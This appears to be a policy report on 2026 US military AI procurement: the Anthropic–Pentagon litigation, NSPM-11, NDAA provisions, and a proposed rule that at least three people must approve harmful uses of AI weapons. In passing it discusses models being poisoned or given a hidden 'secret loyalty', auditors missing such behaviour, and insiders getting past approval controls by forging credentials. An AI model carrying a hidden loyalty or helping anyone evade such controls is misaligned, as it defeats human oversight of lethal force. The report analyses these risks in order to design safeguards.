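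In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given the company a chance to respond before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

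The government's account of the danger had changed during the case. Michael first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it could do neither, the government argued that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. Those tests offer limited reassurance, because auditors have often missed hidden behaviour in experiments. However, this concern applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

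The D.C. Circuit was much more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military's AI supply during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas doubted that it mattered whether Anthropic could alter the current model. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he said everyone knew the military would need a new one in three months. Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

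On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon, with Katsas writing for the majority and Henderson dissenting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 Act or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job. The two courts considered different statutes, so the second ruling did not directly reverse the first. Together, the rulings left the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its systems but not to impose the wider ban.

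On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations supported the request. They pointed out that only the D.C. Circuit hears challenges under the 2018 Act, so its reading applies nationwide (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

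If the September ruling stands, companies will find it hard to insist on safeguards the Pentagon does not want. A Secretary might try to exclude a developer that refused to remove a two-person approval requirement from its software, arguing that the refusal made the developer untrustworthy. The courts might reject that argument, but a supplier with billions of dollars at stake would probably hesitate to test it.

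### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, while both cases were under way, Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a memorandum President Biden signed in October 2024. It orders agencies to adopt AI faster, and four of its provisions concern who controls a system.

The first requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. It also bars anyone outside the government from materially modifying such a system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The aim is sensible, since a supplier, or a hacker who had broken into the supplier, might otherwise be able to switch off a targeting system in the middle of a battle. But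 the wording does not make clear whether government approval would also permit a company to keep the power to prevent use. If it would not, OpenAI's filters might violate the memorandum even if the Pentagon had agreed to them.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes their work as subcontractors. An agency head may grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as operations or testing, but must report each one in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress. Its policies also forbid unlawful surveillance, so an agency could in theory use the termination requirement against a company that helped with illegal spying, though the same agency might have ordered the spying.

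The third provision gives agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. The memorandum is meant to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to give officials models as good as the public's. Davidson and colleagues recommended using several suppliers for a different reason, to limit the damage that one company's secret loyalty could do. Having several vendors could serve both purposes, but it also weakens each vendor's bargaining position, as Anthropic found when OpenAI signed within hours.

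The new version of Directive 3000.09 must ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The memorandum defines that chain as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective".

The word "lawful" could be useful, because an order to surround a legislature and keep the President in office would have an illegal objective and so, under this definition, would not come through the chain of command. Engineers could cite the definition to justify building drones that reject such an order. But the memorandum does not name anyone to decide whether an objective is lawful, and a President would surely claim that his was. The definition also describes a line of individuals, each of whom may act alone, so a fleet that instantly obeyed any apparently lawful order from the Secretary of Defense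 would be following the chain of command.

The provision on suppliers has the same gap. It covers companies and adversaries, so it does not apply to an official who can disable or alter a system single-handedly. One administrator could approve a modification on behalf of the "Federal Government." The memorandum also requires systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action, but it does not specify who.

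The memorandum does not forbid a two-person rule, though, and a programme office could write one into a specification today without violating the President's policy. If two officials hold the necessary credentials, the supplier cannot disable the system, and the chain of command remains intact.

Outsiders have little means of enforcing the memorandum, which creates no rights enforceable in court and calls for a classified annex. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, note that it makes the military chain of command accountable for AI, with no role for external regulators. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does state that commanders and agency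 heads remain responsible for protecting civil liberties, but this helps only if their superiors choose to hold them accountable.

### New contract language

The Pentagon's next instructions on buying AI dealt with political bias. On 20 October 2026 John Tenaglia, who directs its contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders guidance on a July 2025 executive order on "woke AI". The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into these models unless users ask for the judgements or can readily see them.

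Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that Tenaglia supplied three templates. The office that needs the model uses the first to select what the vendor must disclose. The second lists the documents for bidders to provide, and the third contains language for the contract itself. Officials can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase, but compliance with the underlying policy is mandatory. According to the guidance, a reseller may know much less about a model than its developer does.

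The guidance does not mention secret loyalties or the number of people who must approve an order. The neutrality rule would already prohibit a hidden preference for one political party, but it might not cover hidden obedience to one general. Still, the guidance shows that the Pentagon is willing to demand documents about how a developer shaped a model's behaviour, and that one office can distribute standard wording for this across the services. The Pentagon could use similar templates to ask who could change the model during training and which official's credentials it accepts.

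The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had proposed its own clause by March 2026. The draft would extend the "any lawful" standard to civilian purchases and bar AI systems from refusing to produce data or analyses because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". It would reach agencies that police Americans directly, so it could affect domestic power as much as the military terms do. A refusal required by law would presumably not count as discretionary, but the draft would make it risky for a developer to refuse when it is unclear whether the law requires it.

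### Who should decide?

The Pentagon had a good argument against letting Anthropic decide. Amodei is not an elected official, and a company that can forbid a military operation holds a power the Constitution gives to Congress and the President. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, an executive could have delayed a response to an attack. A different company might use the same power to favour a party, a foreign customer or its own chief executive, which is one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues describe.

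Anthropic's demands were narrower than Hegseth's language suggested. Its two limits were in the terms from the start, and a buyer does not lose control of its army by accepting a restriction. Amodei publicly accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. But Anthropic took no known action to stop that use, and Amodei later confirmed that he had no objection to it. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

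"Any lawful use" is a weak limit because the buyer judges what is lawful. The term adds nothing to existing law, and during an operation the government is often the only one interpreting that law. This is reasonable for an ordinary purchase such as an Army truck, where the manufacturer has no say in how the Insurrection Act is interpreted. It is more dangerous when the product can replace people who might have refused to do the work. Congress could settle the matter by writing the limits into law, as several bills in 2026 tried to do.

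Anthropic's limits would have given some protection against a seizure of power. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would have kept human operators involved, and the ban on using Claude for mass surveillance would have made it harder for a plotter to track opponents. But even if the Pentagon had accepted both limits, one official could still have commanded every human-supervised drone or held the only password for software updates. OpenAI's published terms and Memorandum 11 don't prevent this either.

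## Requirements before Congress in 2026

In June 2026, while courts were hearing Anthropic's two lawsuits, members of Congress tried to write limits on military AI into law, mainly through the NDAA for fiscal 2027. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version, H.R. 8800, on 4 June after a series of politically charged debates, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee finished its version, S. 4784, on 10 June.

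Neither the NDAA nor the defence funding bill appears to have become law by early December. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists floor debate on H.R. 8800 but no final text. POGO, a watchdog group, has described the NDAA as "almost done". The funding bill seems further behind. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), is dated 15 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year it would fund. Negotiators may still change or drop any of the 2027 provisions described here.

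### The Senate's rules for weapons and targeting software

Section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would put rules on autonomous weapons into Title 10, where a Secretary of Defense could not rewrite them. Section 1653 deals separately with human oversight of the use of force. Section 1647 largely follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced on 8 June, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it, according to the Arms Control Association. The section opens with a policy to "maximize uses of autonomy", so the committee clearly does not want to slow automation.

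The section would cover lethal autonomous weapons and AI that helps people find, validate or engage targets. That would close a large gap in Directive 3000.09, which leaves out software that recommends targets to human pilots. The section would not cover unarmed drones or the strategic advice software that a few officials hack in one of Davidson and colleagues' coup scenarios.

"To the maximum extent practicable", each system would have to:

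- allow operators to supervise it during a mission
- let commanders or operators intervene in or stop its use of force at all stages
- let people take manual control if it is degraded, jammed, spoofed or under attack
- give operators enough information about its status and decision logic to control it
- keep records of target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions, so that reviewers can check an engagement afterwards

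The duties on supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". This qualifier has a legitimate use, since an underwater drone may be unable to receive a signal telling it to stop. But a contractor could also leave out the radio link and then cite the design as the reason supervision was not appropriate.

The word "or" in "commanders or operators" matters more for single-official control, because a system complies even if only the commander can stop a strike. If an operator could also stop a strike that the commander had ordered, two people would have some say in it. The bill's definition of "ultimate human responsibility" has the same weakness. It requires that "a human commander or operator" be able to understand and control the weapon, so one person is enough to satisfy it.

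Another clause requires operators to keep a means to deactivate systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior", whereas the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles mention only unintended behaviour. Under the Senate wording, a drone fleet that accurately attacked a parliament building on a general's orders would be behaving illegally, and its operators should be able to switch it off. That phrase is probably the most useful in the section for preventing a coup. The safeguard would still fail if the general operated the fleet himself or could cancel the operators' credentials, and the clause forbids neither.

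The bill requires a log of operators' actions, which would help investigators, but it does not mention commanders' orders. It also does not require anyone outside the chain of command to hold a copy, so an official who had misused a system might be able to delete the evidence.

The bill would also create a central repository of incidents, modelled on the reporting systems that airlines and pilots use. Staff would have to report failures, near misses and cases where a system chose targets "inconsistent with commander intent or rules of engagement". An unlawful attack that matched the commander's intent could still be reportable if it broke the rules of engagement. Operators could report concerns about reliability or a poor interface without fear of reprisal, but that protection does not explicitly cover concerns about an order.

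### Two bans with exceptions

The Secretary could not use AI or autonomy for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This ban, similar to one that members of both parties sought in 2023, would keep the decision with a human, but that human would still be the President acting alone. It might not preserve the role of the two officers in each launch centre, since software that authenticates an order and sends the launch command is arguably carrying out someone else's decision. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act does more to protect their role because it covers human action in carrying out the President's decision.

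The second ban covers tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States in ways the Constitution does not permit. It exempts activities that follow "applicable provisions of law", so it has much the same weakness as OpenAI's published terms. A later clause applies the section's requirements only to lethal autonomous weapons and targeting AI, so Pentagon lawyers could argue that the ban does not cover a model used only for surveillance.

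### One signature instead of three

Section 1647 of the Senate bill would set a lower minimum for review than Directive 3000.09, although the Arms Control Association describes it as codifying the directive's process. Instead of the directive's three approvals at each stage, the bill would require one. That approval could come from the under secretary for research and engineering or from anyone the Secretary of Defense picked, and the approver would only have to consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A Secretary who wanted a weapon fielded quickly could therefore choose the person who verified it. The Pentagon could keep the three approvals in its own directive, but it is already rewriting the directive.

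The bill is stricter in other respects. It has no general waiver like the directive's. Each verification would expire after three years, and the system would then need a new review. Weapons that had escaped review under an earlier exemption would also need one. But a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system would count as verified. An update that let one officer issue orders that previously required two officers might qualify as substantially similar, since the drone would fly and shoot exactly as before.

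DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, would have to ensure that covered systems work as expected against an adaptive enemy, "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so a programme could not avoid the tests by using the separate software pathway. Testers would look for failures, unexpected behaviour and interference by "unauthorized parties". Like the directive, the bill does not define that phrase or tell testers to try misusing a commander's valid credentials. It also gives DOT&E's director no power to stop a weapon that fails.

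### Kelly's certificate and the other proposals

The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4682, would bar the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) certified it. Senator Mark Kelly, whose bill it is, worked on the proposal with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The director would have to find that the weapon allows for ultimate human responsibility and that testers have checked its safety and security, with new tests after any significant software update. An independent team would also have to attack the system as an enemy might, with jamming, spoofing and other manipulation.

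The Senate committee took much of its text from Kelly, including most of the design duties and the incident repository, but section 1647 omits his certificate. This is a substantial loss, because the certificate would require a Secretary of Defense to get another official's agreement before fielding such a weapon. Nuclear certification works similarly. The protection would still be limited, because the President can dismiss the director and a certified weapon could obey a single commander. Kelly's definition of human responsibility also refers to "a human commander or operator".

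Kelly would also have required classified briefings to Congress on the incident repository at least twice a year. Section 1647 requires only an annual report, until 2037, on how the Pentagon is administering the whole section.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons, which the committee text allows. This would address a weakness in a ban that covers only launch decisions, since a President who chooses from options prepared by an AI system may be making the decision only formally. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate proposals. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

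H.R. 8800, the House bill, would require the Pentagon to identify the humans who authorise, supervise and end a use of force. This would make it harder for a commander to blame the software, and investigators would know whom to question. One official could still fill all three roles, and so control a use of force alone, unless Congress required a different person for each.

### Tampering at the supplier

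Section 1634 of the Senate bill addresses the risk that someone alters a model before the military receives it. It covers contractors that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a developer that has. A covered contractor that resells another developer's model would therefore have to get the required information from that developer.

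These companies would have to report how they vet staff, control access to their models and prevent sabotage. They would also report "deceptive behavior" by a model, back doors, and unauthorised changes to training data or safety filters. They would confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate, and would report acute risks within 72 hours. The Secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees.

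This could expose a rogue engineer who had given a model a secret loyalty. It would work less well against a chief executive who had ordered the tampering, because the executive would also control the company's report. The bill's guidance on reducing insider threats is voluntary and focuses on foreign spies.

Two other sections come close to regulating control paths for AI agents. Section 1641 calls for a framework specifying who is "authorized to develop, publish, and modify" agents. Section 1642 requires binding security standards by 15 December 2027, covering what agents may do and when someone may change their permissions. Neither section requires a second person to approve a change, but officials could add that requirement to the standards without new legislation.

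### Rules already in force

Three provisions of the fiscal 2026 NDAA have applied since December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop security rules for its AI contractors, covering insider threats, tampering and theft, and to write them into its procurement rules. Officials had to report to Congress on this by 16 June 2026.

Section 1533 required the Pentagon to form a cross-department team by 1 June 2026 to develop a common way of assessing AI models. The framework is due in June 2027, and assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. The section's threshold of 500 users suits office software better than weapons, because a drone fleet with a dozen operators could do far more damage than a chatbot with 5,000 users.

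Section 1535 required a steering committee to be set up by 1 April 2026. The committee must study AI more advanced than anything then available and report by 31 January 2027. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it. It can recommend a rule against control by a single official but cannot impose one on the Secretary.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the three deadlines that fell in 2026.

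### Could an authorised official still act alone?

| Provision | Deciding words or terms | Would it stop an authorised official acting alone? |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4784, section 1647: intervention | "commanders or operators" | No, unless someone besides the commander can stop the system |
| Section 1647: deactivation | "unintended or illegal behavior" | Possibly, if a separate operator holds the switch |
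| Section 1647: manual fail-safes | "degraded, jammed, spoofed" | No; they deal with breakdowns and enemy attacks |
| Section 1647: senior review | "or a designee of the Secretary of Defense" | No; one person can verify the weapon |
| Section 1647: records | "post-engagement review" | No; they help investigators afterwards |
| Section 1647: incident repository | "commander intent or rules of engagement" | No; it also works afterwards |
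| Section 1647: DOT&E testing | "unauthorized parties" | No; the tests are not aimed at people with valid authority |
| Section 1647: nuclear ban | "decision to initiate the launch" | No; the President can still decide alone |
| S. 4784, section 1634 | "any known or suspected material incident" | No; the supplier reports on itself |
| S. 4784, sections 1641 and 1642 | "authorized to develop, publish, and modify" | Only if officials add a second approval |
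| S. 4682 | "unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation certifies" | Yes for fielding the weapon, no for using it |
| H.R. 8800 | Identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force | No, if one person may fill every role |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1513 | Security rules for contractors | No; it protects the model from the supplier's staff and outsiders |
| Fiscal 2026, section 1533 | Assessment of models, with a threshold of 500 users | No |
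| Fiscal 2026, section 1535 | Study and report | No |

Most of these provisions would still do some good. A weapon is safer if people can stop it, its records are reliable, and it has been independently tested. A rule requiring two approvals would also be hard to enforce without records. But the drafters were mainly concerned with machines that act without people, and with spies and enemies who interfere with those machines.

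### A smaller test office and a larger command

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut DOT&E's funding by about two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the President's defence request in that bill at about $1.07 trillion, so the cut would save only a tiny share of it. Section 1647 would also make the office responsible for testing a large new group of systems. The section lets the director appoint a designee, and a director without enough staff might well hand the work to the service that wants the weapon. The NDAA's testing rules will be much less effective unless Congress refuses the cut.

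Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. Until then, the project's leaders are Owen West, who is on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Vincent reports that both answer directly to Hegseth.

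The Autonomous Warfare Command's mission is to build, sustain and use uncrewed systems across the armed forces. Hegseth said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The military case for this is good, because people who use drones in combat learn quickly which ones fail. But if the same commander helps write the specification, accepts the delivery and gives the orders, any limits the specification places on the commander's power are unlikely to be strict.

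The plan may be less centralised than it sounds. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units, and that each service would set up its own component command. The Senate committee's version, in section 917, is a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command responsible for joint training, doctrine and the use of these systems through other parts of the military.

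Congress has leverage while the new autonomous command is still being set up, because a new combatant command needs a statute and the Senate must confirm a four-star commander. Legislators could make a second approval for armed operations at home a condition of creating the command. Funding gives them less leverage. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reports that the start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill that may not pass. Reconciliation bills are budget bills that need only a simple majority in the Senate, and Senate rules make it difficult to attach policy conditions to them.

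### The case against detailed statutes

Apart from the constitutional dispute about binding a President, the main objection to these bills is that Congress cannot keep up with the technology. Drone units in Ukraine survive by changing their equipment and software as the enemy adapts. If a law required a long test after every change, soldiers could be left with drones the enemy had already learned to jam. Senate appropriators complain in their explanatory statement about "the lagging pace of acquisitions".

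Technical details in a statute can also go out of date. Section 1637 of the Senate bill, on competition, defines a foundation model as one with at least a billion parameters, though smaller models may later be as capable. Section 1647 mistakenly refers to exemptions in its subsection (c), when they are in subsection (d). Congress would have to pass another law to correct this, while the Pentagon could correct such an error in its own directive with a memo.

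However, Congress passes an NDAA every year and can use it to correct the previous one. S. 4784 includes two sections of such technical corrections. A statute can also set the principle and leave the technical details to officials. Kelly's bill would give DOT&E 18 months to publish testing standards. Section 1647 would apply the full set of tests only to systems whose failure could do serious harm. These answers are fairly convincing for testing methods, but less so for the number of people who must approve an armed operation, because the officials filling in the details might be the ones the rule was meant to restrain.

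Section 1647's emergency provision is also too broad. Under it, nothing in the section may prevent the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in a "national security crisis". The bill does not define a crisis or specify who can declare one, and a leader planning to stay in office unlawfully would almost certainly claim one existed.

A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless Congress renews it, would limit the damage from an outdated rule. The Senate committee described section 1647 as "temporary in nature" until the technology needs less oversight, but it set no end date and did not specify who decides when that point has arrived, so the Pentagon could argue that it already has.

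Even a dated sunset is risky for a rule that restrains powerful officials, because they can wait for the rule to expire and block its renewal. The Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, by contrast, restrains an executive who wants an army, because the money stops if Congress does nothing. It would be safer to have the permission to use the weapon expire instead. Section 1647's three-year verifications are a step toward this, although the text does not expressly require the military to stop using a weapon whose verification has run out.

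## How a requirement against single-official control could be written and certified

None of the 2026 bills sets a minimum number of people who must agree before someone uses an AI weapon. Such a rule would have to list the harmful effects the buyer wants to prevent and set a minimum for each.

### The smallest group that could do it

The rule could require that no group of fewer than *k* people be able to bring about any listed effect, even by using everything its members have, including passwords, keys, physical access and authority over subordinates. If *k* is three, a general must be unable to bring about a listed effect alone or with one accomplice.

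If κ(*e*) is the size of the smallest group that can cause effect *e*, the system passes when κ(*e*) ≥ *k* for every effect on the list. The control path that needs the fewest people determines κ(*e*), so if six paths each need three people and a seventh needs only one, κ(*e*) is one.

Computer scientists call the general idea separation of duty. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri) defines it for computer permissions to mean that no group of fewer than *k* users may together hold every permission needed for a sensitive task. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar measure to AI agents. Its "authority cut" is the smallest number of signers who could produce a valid approval for a false claim. That number is one if a single signature is enough and two if the rule requires two of three signatures.

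A military buyer needs a broader definition, because the authority cut assumes that nobody shares or forges credentials or tampers with the software that checks approvals. A senior insider might do any of these things, so the definition must also count replacing that software as a way to cause the effect.

The rule should also count people, not accounts, so a colonel with three log-ins counts once. A clerk who must forward whatever the colonel sends should not count, because the nuclear two-person rule requires each person to be able to detect a wrong act by the other.

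A rule that bars anyone from holding two permissions at once can fail when people change jobs. Li and colleagues give the example of Bob, who may order goods but not pay for them. After Bob places an order, his employer moves him to a job where he can authorise payments but no longer place orders, and he pays for his own order. In the same way, an officer could request a mission on Monday, move to an approver's post on Tuesday and approve it. To prevent this, the system has to record who took each step of a mission and reject a second step by the same person.

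Li and colleagues proved that checking such a rule is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every large case. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) explains informally that the checker may have to consider every group smaller than the threshold. This should be manageable for a weapon. If 200 people have some access to a fleet and *k* is three, a computer can easily check the 200 individuals and 19,900 pairs, but finding out what each person can really do is much harder.

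### A fleet of 1,000 armed drones

Suppose a military command has 1,000 armed drones at several bases. The buyer lists four effects:

- an attack inside the United States
- an operation with more than 50 drones in the air at once
- a change in whose orders the drones obey
- a shutdown of the whole fleet for more than an hour

The fourth effect is on the list because a plotter might want to switch off drones that could defend the government. The buyer sets *k* at three for all four effects. Five officials in separate offices hold approval keys, and at least three of them must approve any order that would cause a listed effect. The commander who requests the mission may not be one of the five.

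| Control path | How one person could misuse it | A rule that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission orders | Send out the whole fleet as 20 missions of 50 drones | Three approvals, with all drones in the air counted together |
| Target rules | Redefine a crowd as a hostile force | Three approvals for any change |
| Model updates | Load a model that obeys one officer | Three approvals, and an approval check outside the model |
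| Credentials | Create three approver keys and use them all | Three people to issue a key, each of whom confirms the holder's identity |
| Log deletion | Erase the traces of failed attempts | A copy that nobody in the command can delete |
| Emergency override | Declare an emergency and skip the approvals | An override that works only for close defence |
| Appointment of approvers | Replace all five with loyal followers | A waiting period and immediate notice to Congress |

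Suppose the contractor secures every path except credentials, which one administrator manages. The administrator creates three approver keys under other officials' names and signs an order with all of them. The drones verify the three signatures and take off. Even if the five real approvers are honest and alert, they have no chance to refuse the order because nobody asked them to approve it.

Deleting logs would let a plotter try the other six paths repeatedly without getting caught, though it would not launch a drone by itself.

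### Approvals that a drone can check

With k-of-n authorisation, the drone must confirm that at least k of n approvers agreed, here three of five. The simplest method is to collect three digital signatures. Each approver has a private key that produces signatures and a matching public key that can only check them. The drone stores the five public keys and counts valid signatures from different people.

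A threshold signature combines the approvals into one signature. The method first splits a single private key into shares. If the key is 7, for example, the shares could be points on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The first person gets the value at *x* = 1, which is 10, the second gets 13 and the third gets 16. Any two people can work out the line from their points and find the key, which is the value at *x* = 0, but one point isn't enough because a line through it could have any value there. A three-of-five rule uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems do the same arithmetic with very large numbers.

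The approvers do not have to put the key back together to use it. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, in *RFC 9591*, a published specification for one such method, FROST, describe two rounds:

1. Each participating approver generates random values for one-time use and publishes commitments to them, which prevents certain forgeries.
2. Each approver receives the order and the others' commitments and uses a key share to compute part of a signature.

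A coordinator then combines the parts. The drone checks the result against one public key, exactly as if one person had signed.

The mathematics does not rule out every form of control by one person. If one trusted "dealer" generates the key and hands out the shares, the dealer knows the whole key and could keep a copy. The approvers can avoid this by generating the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it. The coordinator cannot forge a signature but can block one, so a fleet would need more than one coordinator or none. Connolly and colleagues also recommend that signers check what they are signing. If one technician controls the approvers' screens, all five could see a training flight while signing an attack.

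FROST is also not designed to resist a future quantum computer, a drawback for drones that may serve for decades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is gathering alternatives. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit designs as reference material, an earlier stage than setting a standard. By October NIST had listed 60 preview proposals over three rounds. Several were for ML-DSA, a signature method NIST has already standardised to resist quantum attacks. The full submissions are still to come.

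Separate signatures are probably better for this fleet because they show who approved the order, which a threshold signature does not, and a drone has room for five public keys. A threshold signature would make more sense for a device that can check only one signature.

Each approval should authorize only one action. In the scheme that Zhu and colleagues tested, the checking program confirms that enough different people have signed, that their signatures cover this action, and that the approval has not expired. Without the last two checks, a commander who received approval for a strike abroad on Monday could reuse it to attack a different target on Friday.

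### How many approvers?

The right number of officials depends on how likely they are to abuse the system and how easy they are to reach. For illustration, suppose each official has a 5% chance of being willing to abuse the fleet, is reachable 90% of the time, and is independent of the others in both respects.

| Approvals required | Chance that enough officials would abuse the fleet | Chance that enough officials are reachable |
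|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.38% | 99.98% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 59% |

For three of five, the chance of abuse is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five officials are willing:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

Requiring approval from three of five officials lowers the risk of abuse to about 0.12%, a little under a fortieth of the risk from one official. It also makes approval easier to get than relying on one person, who may be asleep. Requiring all five would make abuse almost impossible, but legitimate orders would fail to get approval four times in ten.

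The low risk depends heavily on the assumption that the approvers are independent, which is the least realistic part of the calculation. If there is even a 1% chance that somebody has chosen all five for their personal loyalty, the risk rises to about 1.1%, almost ten times as high. An overlooked way around the approvers raises the risk more. If instead one administrator with the same 5% chance of abuse can issue credentials alone, the total risk is about 5.1%, slightly higher than with a single approver and no other weakness.

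The result is the same if one superior can replace all five approvers at will. A superior who wants to abuse the fleet can keep replacing people until three agree, so the risk returns to that one person's 5%. Superiors usually know whom to ask, so they would probably need few replacements. If they picked candidates at random, they would go through 60 on average to find three who were willing, and that many dismissals would attract attention.

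Stopping the fleet calls for different approval thresholds. If any one of the five approvers can recall a mission, somebody will almost always be reachable. But there is a 23% chance that at least one of them would misuse that power. A sensible compromise would let one approver recall a single mission and require three to ground the fleet for more than an hour.

### Sample wording

Drafters could borrow a good deal from existing security standards. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, includes options for requiring two people to approve system changes and the deletion of backups. myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* adds that both must have the expertise to judge whether a change is correct. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the people who manage access should not also manage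 the audit records. NIST has a similar two-person rule for contractors that hold sensitive government information, which The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e* summarises as dual authorisation for critical or sensitive operations.

These texts leave the organisation to decide which actions are critical. They also say little about who appoints the two people. The sample wording below is the report's own and does not come from any bill, regulation or contract. A statute could read:

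> (a) The Department of Defense may not field a covered AI system until the certifying official finds in writing that no group of fewer than three people can cause a listed effect within seven days. (b) The official shall examine every control path, including software, credentials, records, overrides and the appointment of approvers. (c) The certificate expires after one year, or when anyone changes the system in a way that could affect the finding. The Department may not operate a covered system without a current certificate. (d) Nobody may waive this section for operations inside the United States. Any other waiver requires the written approval of three officials, lasts no more than 30 days, and takes effect only after notice to the congressional defense committees. (e) This section applies to every purchase, including one made by other transaction agreement.

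The seven-day wait is a concession to the President's power to dismiss officials. Congress can hardly prevent the President from replacing the approvers, but it can refuse to pay for drones that accept a replacement's key immediately. The President would still choose the approvers, which makes the rule easier to defend in court than the 1867 law on Grant's orders. But a determined President could have three compliant approvers after a week, so the rule would do little more than give Congress, the courts and the public that time to react.

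A DFARS clause would put matching duties on the supplier:

> The Contractor shall list every person and account, including those of subcontractors and model developers, that can change what the system does. The Contractor shall not retain any means for fewer than three people to cause a listed effect. The Contractor shall give the certifying official the access needed to test this requirement before delivery and after each update, and shall report any breach to that official and the Contracting Officer within 72 hours. The Government may reject the system until the official certifies it. The Contractor shall include this clause in every subcontract for the system's AI models, software or approval hardware.

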